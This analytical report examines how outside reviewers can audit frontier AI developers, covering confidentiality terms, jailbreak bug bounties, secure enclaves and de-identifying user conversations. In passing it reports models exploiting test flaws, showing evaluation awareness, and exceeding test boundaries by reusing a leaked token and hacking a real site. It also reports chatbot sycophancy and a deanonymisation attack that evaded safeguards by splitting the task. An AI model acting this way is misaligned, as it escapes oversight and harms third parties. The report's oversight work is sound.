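In 2026, Google DeepMind said it made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tested version and the release. Under wording like OpenAI's publication excerpt, such a difference could leave the tested version permanently classed as non-public. A contract can avoid this by treating a tested version as released once the developer releases a model that differs from it only slightly.

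The companies also differ on whether they keep evaluators' prompts. Google DeepMind said it doesn't log or retain them, while OpenAI offers zero data retention on request when technically feasible, which it isn't for some new products. The EU's code of practice goes further, since developers that sign it promise not to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A reviewer with secret test questions should get this commitment into the contract before sending the first prompt.

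### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. AI developers have adapted bug bounties to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts. These programmes can have stricter confidentiality terms than full evaluations, even when participants test a model that the public already uses.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, or details of the safeguards and the models. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish everything participants submit.

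OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biology questions. Its NDA covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, raised the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA. Under the researcher excerpt, an academic could publish results from a generally available model without approval, but someone who got the same results through the bounty could not.

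Some of this secrecy is justified. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and one that no longer works on Anthropic's models may still work on another company's. But the danger comes from the prompt and the answers it produces. A participant could safely report that a jailbreak existed, how many of the questions it got the model to answer, and how long the company took to fix it. Those facts would help the public judge the safeguards, but the bounty terms keep them secret too.

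Other bounty programmes give researchers more freedom. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers in Google's AI programme decide when to disclose a flaw, though Google expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if the disclosure puts users in immediate danger. Meta asks researchers for reasonable time to investigate before they disclose a flaw publicly. These programmes deal largely with security and privacy flaws, where a fix usually removes most of the danger, so their terms would need an exception for biology.

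### For and against approval rights

OpenAI says it reviews and approves drafts to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. An outsider can easily reveal a secret without noticing. For example, the cost and running time of a test might together reveal the size of an unreleased model. Developers also argue more broadly that they will share less information if they can't control what happens to it afterwards.

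Accuracy matters because small details of a test can change the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 29, 2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator who unknowingly set the budget too low would underestimate the model, and the developer is well placed to notice the mistake.

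OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR considered the review reasonable for a public report that was not meant as formal oversight, and said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. That reasoning would not apply to an audit that a regulator relies on.

Critics object that a developer with approval rights over publication is still partly judging itself. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticised companies for writing their own tests and grading themselves. When a developer has approval rights, an outsider does the grading, but the developer can decide whether the results are published. The Future of Life Institute counts freedom to publish as one of four parts of an evaluator's independence, alongside affiliation, choice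 of methods and access.

An approval right can also affect a report before the developer reads it, because a reviewer who expects objections may soften a sentence in the first draft. A record of redactions won't show that change. How much this distorts findings is an empirical question.

The critics have the better argument about the veto, although the developers are right to want to see drafts. Developers need the power to remove secrets from a report and a chance to point out mistakes, but they don't need the power to block the whole report.

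### Alternative clauses and their costs

#### Review limited to confidentiality

The simplest alternative lets the developer remove secrets and comment on everything else. A clause could read:

> The developer may require the removal of only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone cause serious harm. It must identify each passage it wants removed and give the reason. It may comment on the rest of the report, but the reviewer decides whether to make changes.

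METR used a similar division for its Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which could then approve the use of non-public evidence.

Terms covering dangerous details could start from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's position. Its essay, as summarised by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues for maximum transparency while withholding sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyber datasets and jailbreaks. Part of the reasoning is that published test material can contaminate later tests, so the exception protects evaluators as well as the public.

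The drawback for the developer is that it can no longer stop a report it considers wrong. It can publish a reply, but fewer people may read the reply than the report. The two sides may also disagree about what is secret. A developer might call the figure "12 of 500 runs" a trade secret because it reveals something about an unreleased model. The contract could let an independent lawyer or technical expert, bound by the same NDA, decide such disputes, but that takes time and money.

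The parties can prevent some disputes by agreeing in advance on facts the reviewer may always publish. They could use the list in OpenAI's playbook, although the playbook doesn't deal with NDAs or approval rights. It recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. These details are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which is a large exception.

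The playbook's examples show why the details matter. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5, the model showed little sign of deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the relevant samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test. If the contract barred Apollo from reporting its findings about the reasoning, readers would learn only that the model showed little sign of underperforming. Attaching the playbook's list to the contract as pre-approved content would remove most of the uncertainty about what reviewers may publish, with little downside for the developer.

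#### A fixed review period

A deadline prevents a developer from blocking publication by never answering. The contract might give the developer 15 working days to request changes, after which the reviewer may publish. If the findings are meant to inform a release decision, the deadline should fall before the release.

A real secret could get out because someone missed an email. A developer busy with a product launch might also request more removals than necessary, just to be safe. Allowing one extension for dangerous details, say of 10 working days, would cover the most serious cases, and requiring a reason for each removal would discourage blanket requests.

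Laws can set similar deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Illinois measure SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but this deadline doesn't settle what the developer may redact.

#### A right to describe the terms

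Readers can judge a report better if they know whether the developer could block it, who paid for it and which records the reviewer saw. The contract should therefore let the reviewer disclose these facts and say whether it withheld anything important. The developer gives up little by agreeing to this, since it can still keep the price and its security procedures secret. The main disadvantage for the developer is that other reviewers will learn what terms it has accepted and may ask for the same.

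A reviewer that can't get any of the other changes should still insist on this one, because it lets the reviewer state in the report that the developer had the right to block publication. Readers can then discount the findings as they see fit.

#### A right to report serious danger

None of OpenAI's excerpts gives reviewers an express right to warn an authority on their own initiative. The developer may have no duty to do so either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments in such cases. A reviewer could therefore find evidence of a serious danger that no one else outside the company would hear about.

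The clause on reporting serious dangers needs to define what counts as one, such as agents evading the developer's control or a model giving real help with a biological weapon. It should name the authority that receives the report and limit the report to the records needed to explain the danger. It could also require the reviewer to tell the developer first and wait 48 hours before reporting, unless waiting would make the danger worse.

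A developer may respond to such a clause by withholding its most sensitive records, which would weaken the review. A false alarm could also delay a product, and a government office might leak what it receives or lack the staff to assess it. Choosing a body that already tests unreleased models, such as the British institute, would reduce the risks of leaks and understaffing.

Anthropic has accepted broader sharing in a related programme, Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. The original terms barred participants from sharing findings outside the programme, partly because the participants had wanted secrecy. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic revised the terms in May 2026 to let participants share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure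 standards. However, the participants were mostly looking for flaws in software, so Anthropic might not accept similar terms for findings about its own models.

#### Protection for whistleblowers

A right to report is of limited use if the developer can punish the reviewer for using it. The contract can bar the developer from ending access, withholding payment or suing because of a good-faith report to the named authority. It should give the same protection to individuals on both sides, because the reviewer's management may disagree with the employee who read the transcripts, and the developer's staff may have told the reviewer where to look. Whistleblower laws protect some of these people regardless of what they have signed, but a contract can also protect outside researchers and contractors whom those laws may not cover.

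The contract should also rule out any non-disparagement promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Developers will worry that someone could leak trade secrets and then claim to have acted in good faith. Protecting only reports made to the named authority addresses most of that concern. A reviewer's employee who sent transcripts to the authority would be protected even if their suspicion proved wrong, but one who posted them online would still be in breach of the NDA.

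## Choosing how reviewers reach the records

After signing the agreement, the developer and the reviewer have to decide where the records will be kept during the review. A reviewer who holds copies can recheck them when someone disputes a finding, but the copies could be stolen. If the developer keeps all the records, leaks are less likely, but reviewers depend on the developer each time they need to see the evidence.

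| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the developer sees | What the reviewer can recheck later | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's premises | Complete records within the agreed scope | Potentially every search and every opened file | Notes | Too little time, and no way back to the evidence |
| Developer's interface | Answers to the reviewer's own prompts | Every prompt, though it may agree not to store them | Saved transcripts, plus new runs while access lasts | The developer learns the test questions |
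| File transfer | Copies of the records the developer sends | What it sent, but not how the reviewer uses it | All the files, until the deletion date | A leak from the reviewer's systems |
| Remote execution | Approved results | The reviewer's code and the results | The code and the results | Mistakes that only someone reading the records would notice |
| Secure enclave | The agreed output | Output that both sides agreed to share with it | The output and signed proof of the code | Incomplete or altered input |

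A single review can combine several access methods. File transfer suits test transcripts, which involve no customers. On-site reading suits internal agent transcripts, because the reviewer will want to ask staff to explain them. Remote execution or an enclave makes more sense for counting something across a million user conversations, since nobody could read them all.

### Reading on the developer's premises

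In a simple arrangement, the developer lends the reviewer a computer that can open the agreed records but can't send anything out. The reviewer takes notes while reading, and the developer checks the notes for secrets before the reviewer leaves with them. If the reviewer has a new question after reading a transcript, they can open another log or ask the engineer who ran the agent.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classed on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible. A year later, it was possible at least for short visits. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

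In six days, one person working eight hours a day and spending ten minutes on each transcript would finish 288. A reviewer who wants to cover thousands needs a language model to sort them, and on the developer's premises that will probably be the developer's own model, perhaps the one under review. The reviewer should first test the model on transcripts whose contents are already known.

After leaving, the reviewer has only notes. The contract can require the developer to preserve the records, and the reviewer can write down a hash of each file so that someone can check this later. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash. The developer can safely let the reviewer take away hashes of long transcripts, because nobody can work out the transcripts from them. If a dispute arises a year later, a second reviewer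 can use the hash to confirm that the preserved file is the one the first reviewer read.

### Access through the developer's interface

The developer can give the reviewer a key, a secret code that lets the reviewer's software send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. The model returns answers, sometimes with its raw chain of thought, and the reviewer saves them as transcripts. The reviewer can repeat a test only while the developer keeps that version of the model running, so the contract should specify the version and how long it will stay available.

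An interface of this kind lets reviewers create new records but not see existing ones, so it suits tests better than questions about real use. METR needed to run tests and study real use for its Frontier Risk Report. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them.

#### Zero data retention

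Under zero data retention, the developer's servers still receive and process every test question in readable form, but the developer stores neither the questions nor the answers. This should keep the questions out of future training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models tested. The paper also points out that questions can still leak by accident under zero data retention, and a reviewer has little means of checking.

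The drawback of zero data retention is that the reviewer may hold the only copy of the evidence. Suppose the reviewer reports that an agent altered its logs in 12 of 500 runs, and the developer doubts the figure. The developer can't look up the runs or tell whether the reviewer's transcripts are genuine. If the interface returned only a summary of the model's reasoning, the raw chain of thought no longer exists anywhere. A reviewer who accepts zero data retention should ask for the raw chain of thought with every answer and save it immediately.

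Digital signatures could settle arguments about whether a transcript is genuine. The developer's server would calculate a hash of each prompt and answer, sign it with a secret key, send the signature to the reviewer and store nothing. Anyone could later check the transcript against the signature. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked at three commercial vendors that produce evaluation reports and found that none cryptographically signs the results.

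#### OpenAI's review of outside cybersecurity tests

Missing records matter even more when a test goes wrong. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exceeded the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two outside evaluators.

One was the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. It identified 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. The institute had told the agents which systems were off limits, but it had not explicitly said what they could do on the open internet.

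The other evaluator, Irregular, meant its tests to run offline, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. The target's invented name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review covers how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also covers isolation, credential handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Reporting needed attention because the British institute, which detected the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, did not inform OpenAI until August 3, by OpenAI's account.

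Monitoring is the item most likely to affect a reviewer's independence. A developer that watches a test live might stop a runaway agent sooner, but it also sees the test questions. Leaving monitoring to the evaluator would be better, with a requirement to keep complete logs and report any breach of the boundaries within, say, 24 hours. The British institute's own monitoring caught the problem, but only three days after the evaluation started.

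### Transferring files to the reviewer

File transfer gives the reviewer the most freedom. The developer exports the records, removes whatever the contract allows, encrypts the files and sends them. The reviewer can search them with any tool, ask a colleague under the same NDA for a second opinion, and return to them when someone questions a finding. The developer doesn't learn which transcripts interested the reviewer. OpenAI shared its gpt-oss test transcripts with outside assessors this way.

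However, the developer can't take the files back if they leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give an example involving a model instead of transcripts. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer that sends out transcripts also relies on the reviewer's security.

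#### METR's precautions

METR described its precautions in February 2026. Staff start document and chat channel names with one of six confidentiality levels, so nobody has to remember what is secret. They use the animal codenames even in private, saying "playful-panda lab" when both people know which company it is. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its analysis code that only the people involved can open.

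Many of the precautions guard against small slips. METR warns staff about poor soundproofing, bets on public prediction markets, and meeting titles that appear on the displays outside meeting rooms. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something can reveal information. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also restricts most services to approved devices and controls which programs can run on its computers.

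#### The two security incidents

These precautions didn't prevent two incidents that spring, which METR (2026) disclosed on August 31. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the software, which contained a flaw that silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal its key for a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in free credits that the developer had given METR. The key had no spending limit, and the theft didn't stand out because METR's evaluations normally use so much computing.

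In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public transcript viewer. The queries should have reached only public data, but a bug also gave access to unpublished data. The database was not supposed to hold anything from sensitive models, but it contained some sensitive transcripts. An independent security researcher found the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a bounty. Attackers who were targeting METR at the time had probed the same entry point, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or reached any non-public data.

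The May incident should worry developers more than the March theft, although the theft cost more money. METR's rules placed sensitive transcripts behind strict barriers, but those barriers didn't protect the transcripts that were in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. It showed the disclosure to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response to their comments, so the companies under review had some influence even over a reviewer's account of its own security.

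#### RUSI's risk categories and measures

In a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories. They drew on three workshops and input from 39 experts, and had support from Google. The middle column below applies these categories to interaction data.

| Risk | How it could arise with interaction data | Examples of RUSI's measures |
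|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone trains a rival model on a large set of transcripts | Systems that block exports; session logs; a duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Internal agent transcripts reveal how the developer trains its models | Access limited to the task; review of query patterns |
| Model manipulation | Unlikely from reading alone, but possible if the reviewer can also alter the model | No separate entry |
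| Jailbreak | A transcript contains a prompt that defeats the safeguards | Coordinated disclosure; time-limited access |
| Accidental exposure | The reviewer stores transcripts in the wrong database | Secure handling environments; training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses the reviewer's key | Hardware security keys; a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | A former reviewer's account still opens the records | Automatic expiry; checklists for ending access |

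Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, though they describe the ratings as indicative. For evaluation data and results, the category closest to test transcripts, they rate only accidental exposure as high, which fits METR's experience in May. The ratings don't cover deployment data, so they offer little guidance on protecting customers' conversations.

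Some of the measures would weaken an independent review. Session logs can expose the test questions, and reviewers can't recheck their findings once they have destroyed the data. A contract could limit the logs to the time and volume of access, and let the reviewer keep encrypted copies for a fixed period after publication. Hurel and colleagues also make developers alone responsible for the technical controls in every category, although both of METR's incidents began on systems that METR or its staff had set up.

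### Remote execution

With remote execution, the records stay with the developer and the reviewer sends code to run on them. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with the AI research group EleutherAI. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software for analysing private data. The project searched a training dataset, but the same steps would work for transcripts:

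1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but none of its private contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI, acting as the developer, reviewed the code, and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved code ran on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary without the documents themselves.

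The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about certain biological agents, and chose three fairly harmless ones as stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The program used TF-IDF, which scores words highly when they are frequent in one document but rare in the rest. It searched more than 200,000 documents and flagged about 60. In the table, precision is the share of flagged documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the program flagged.

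| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The influenza search missed 43% of the relevant documents, and about four in five of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. OpenMined could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. In a real review nobody would know this, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well their code works before sending it.

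A search of agent transcripts could fail in the same way. A reviewer who searched for delete commands would miss the agent that moved the folder run-418 to a temporary disk and left the nightly cleanup to delete it. Someone reading the transcript would notice the odd destination and widen the search, but a reviewer who sees only a count of zero has no reason to. OpenMined suggests developers could release small samples of documents to help evaluators understand their results. Samples of transcripts should include some that the search didn't flag.

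The developer also reads the reviewer's code, so it learns what the reviewer is looking for. It can refuse to run the code or withhold the results, which amounts to a second veto on top of any right to approve the report. A developer has good reasons to check results that might contain dangerous biological information or a customer's name, but the contract should let the reviewer publish how many queries the developer refused and what kind of information the reviewer was seeking with them.

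OpenMined also acknowledges that evaluators need better assurance that their code ran as specified and on the promised data. Secure enclaves can provide assurance that the code ran as specified.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer that can prove which code it runs and hides its contents from the machine's operator. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes letting reviewers study a model's internal calculations inside an enclave without getting a copy of the model. The design combines the protected hardware with a standard interface for inspecting the model and a controlled way to release results. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production use, but the inspection interface still has to be built and tested.

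#### How the hardware proves which code it runs

Trask and colleagues explain how the proof, known as attestation, works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. As the enclave starts, the system calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs a report of the hashes with its key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

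Before sending any data, the developer and the reviewer each check the signature, confirm that the report is new, and compare its hashes with the ones they expect. They can calculate the expected hashes themselves by building the software from its public source code. If any hash differs, the enclave is running different software, and they send nothing.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the company that owns the computer sees only scrambled data. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), on recent Nvidia systems this protection also covers prompts, answers and model weights on the graphics processors that run AI models, and on the links between those processors. The manufacturer and the computer's operator could still defeat the protection by working together, and a flaw in the software could let data out.

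#### The Gemini pilot

Trask and colleagues report the first such test in which both a leading company's proprietary model and the testers' prompts were secret. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation in that trial took under two hours to run.

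In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, each side uploads its files and code to the enclave, and nothing runs until both have approved it. A side can hide part of its code if the software confirms that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the test prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

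Trask and colleagues acknowledge ways in which the pilot fell short of the full procedure. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and neither the evaluators nor the approved list could cover all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system identically to check its hashes, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. AVERI therefore still had to trust the company whose model it was testing, though it no longer had to send that company its prompts in readable form.

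Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini pilot involved stored interaction data. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* comes closer. It provides working code for an open-source language model that runs inside an enclave and applies instructions agreed on by both sides to private data. A reviewer could use it to count the transcripts in which an agent evades a limit, without anyone outside the company reading them. The post also suggests using the tool to monitor customers with zero data retention, which would restore some of the oversight the developer gives up.

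Trask and colleagues consider the human work of legal agreements and code review to be the main obstacle now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

#### Limiting what comes out

An enclave would give the developer little protection if the reviewer's program could output every transcript. The conference paper's design therefore sends all results through a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave.

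A simple calculation illustrates how such a limit can work. If an output can take $N$ different values, it reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A count between 0 and 500 has 501 possible values, so it reveals at most

$$\log_2 501 \approx 9 \text{ bits}.$$

A table of 20 such counts reveals at most about 180 bits, or about 22 characters of ordinary text. This adds up over repeated runs, and 100 tables could reveal about 18,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. The contract therefore needs to cap the total output as well as each table.

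This limit holds even if the reviewer's program is malicious, provided the table is the only way information can leave. But it restricts only how much information leaves, regardless of how important that information is. A 128-bit encryption key would fit into the 180 bits, and a single yes-or-no answer could confirm that a particular person's conversation is in the data. The developer still has to check what the code calculates, and may need statistical privacy methods for results about users.

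#### The cost in speed

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements from a similar design by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service Pour Demain used. They report that the enclave made runs 33% to 38% slower when tools were attached to copy out a model's internal activity, and they put the slowdown in ordinary use at about 5% to 7%.

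The difference comes from how the inspection tools work. Encryption mainly slows the traffic between a computer's central processor and its graphics processors, and the tools make the model run in a way that requires much more of this traffic. The tools also slow the model without an enclave. In one set of measurements, attaching them raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds before any encryption.

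A reviewer who wants a language model to sort transcripts doesn't need to see the model's internal activity, so the lower figure applies. The enclave would add five to seven hours to a 100-hour job, which is unlikely to affect whether a review goes ahead.

### What an enclave cannot prove

An enclave can prove which code ran, but not that the developer supplied all the data. Suppose a developer's agents completed 10,000 runs in June and destroyed research results in ten of them. The developer loads only the other 9,990 transcripts into an enclave. The agreed program reads each one correctly and reports "0 of 9,990" with a valid attestation. The reviewer then wrongly concludes that the agents destroyed no research results in June, even though the hardware and code worked correctly.

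Adding a hash of the input to the signed output would let a later reviewer confirm that the same 9,990 transcripts went in, but it wouldn't reveal that ten were missing. The enclave also can't detect edits made to a transcript before it was loaded.

Testing a model in an enclave has the same weakness. The enclave proves which weights it loaded, but auditors need other evidence that customers, or the company's own staff, are using the same ones. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, which is true only with that evidence.

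One remedy is to commit the developer to its records as events happen. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes devices on a developer's network that capture evidence of what its AI computers are doing. The reviewer immediately receives signed hashes of this evidence, while the developer keeps the readable version. Later, the reviewer can pick hashes at random and require the developer to load the matching records into a secure environment for checking.

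If the developer had sent the reviewer one hash per run in June, the reviewer would have 10,000 hashes to compare with the transcripts. Ten missing transcripts would leave ten hashes unmatched, and an edited transcript would no longer match its hash. But a reviewer who checked only 300 of the hashes at random would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten missing transcripts. For transcripts, it would be better to have the enclave compare every hash, which takes little computing time.

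The proposal is still at the design stage. According to the full report, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, its security depends on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. The network devices would also have to cover every relevant computer. If a developer ran some agents on a machine without one, the reviewer would have no hashes for those runs and couldn't tell that they were missing. The method also can't help with incidents that happened before the devices were in place. For those, the reviewer has to look for gaps by comparing the developer's records with other traces of the same events.

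## Sharing user conversations without identifying the users

Enclaves and remote execution limit who can read a conversation. De-identification, which means removing or altering details that could show which person a record concerns, limits what a reader can find out about the user. The obvious first step is to delete names and addresses. In this invented message, software has already done that:

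> I'm the only vet on [ISLAND], and I haven't slept properly since the ferry accident in March. My husband [NAME] was the captain. The inquiry opens on Monday, and I've started taking ketamine from the clinic to get through the nights. Don't tell me to see the doctor here. She's his sister.

Anyone who searches the news for a ferry accident in March will find the island and probably the captain's name, and the island has only one vet. The message also exposes the husband and his sister, who may never have used the chatbot. But a safety reviewer has good reason to check whether the chatbot warned her about ketamine and suggested help beyond the local doctor, which requires reading the conversation.

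### How easily AI agents can identify people

AI models can now do searches like this, which used to take a patient investigator. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its Interviewer tool had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some details removed to protect the interviewees. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which revealed the works' authors and sometimes the individual interviewee. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless.

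Later work covered the whole dataset. A first pass in *AgentDoxx* (2026) produced a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 interviews, or 9.9%. Some of those candidates may be wrong, since the same search can suggest different people on different runs. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) kept only cases with verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors, which left 53, about 4%. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which tried the attack on 33 of the scientists, warns that the true rate is uncertain because people have to check the matches by hand.

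Scientists who describe their published research are easier to identify than most chatbot users, but people tell chatbots things they would never tell an interviewer. Even if only 4% of users were identifiable, a sample of 10,000 conversations, each from a different user, would expose 400 people.

### What privacy policies and European law allow

Anthropic's published terms allow it to share summaries more freely than conversations. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Anthropic may share aggregate insights with outside audiences or the public. Participants in its Interviewer studies accept broader sharing, as Anthropic tells them it may share their participation data with selected outside researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices they make during the session.

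In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any sharing of personal data, but it doesn't apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, proposed new tests for anonymity in July. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contains no combination of details unique to one person.
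- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

The vet's message fails all three. Failing one doesn't automatically make data personal, since that also depends on who holds the data and what means they are reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The same transcript could be personal data for the developer, which knows the account holder, and anonymous for a reviewer who has no realistic way to identify that person, though a reviewer with an AI agent and web search often has one.

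The EDPB accepts a reviewer's contractual promise not to identify anyone, such as an NDA, only as a supplement to technical protection, and doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal ban. For a dataset to count as anonymous, the protection must also work for everyone in it. If one conversation in 10,000 identifies its author, the GDPR covers the whole set unless the developer handles that conversation separately.

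A developer may still share personal data if it has a legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) make this easier for genuine research. A company that collected conversations to run a chatbot may pass them to independent researchers without showing that the research is compatible with the original purpose. Both the company and the researchers can often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis, which requires weighing the value of the research against the users' rights.

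Two conditions could cause trouble for a safety review. The first is that health and other sensitive data require an additional justification, such as the user's explicit consent or a specific law. This condition covers the vet's message and most conversations about self-harm or delusions, so the law gives its strictest protection to the conversations that a mental-health review needs most.

The work must also qualify as scientific research. The EDPB lists six factors, and one of them, independence, includes the freedom to publish. The EDPB allows limits on publication that protect trade secrets, and research can qualify without meeting every factor. But a reviewer would have a weaker case if the developer could block the whole report than if it could only remove trade secrets. The publication terms may therefore affect whether the reviewer can lawfully receive the data.

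Developers also have to tell users who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify anyone. A developer that expects outside reviews should mention reviewers in its privacy notice now.

Both sets of guidelines are drafts. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gave October 30 as the end of the consultation on anonymity. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026), EU lawmakers were also debating changes to the GDPR that might affect its definition of personal data.

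### Conversations donated by users

Users can export their own conversations and give them to a researcher. This settles consent, at least for the user, and the developer has no say in what the researcher publishes.

The most detailed studies of donated logs concern people who developed delusions while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Some users uploaded their logs through a survey. Others gave them to the Human Line Project, a support organisation, which removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs.

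The team drew up 28 codes, each a label for something a user or chatbot does, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its agreement with the researchers was 0.566 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.613.

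Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in over 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

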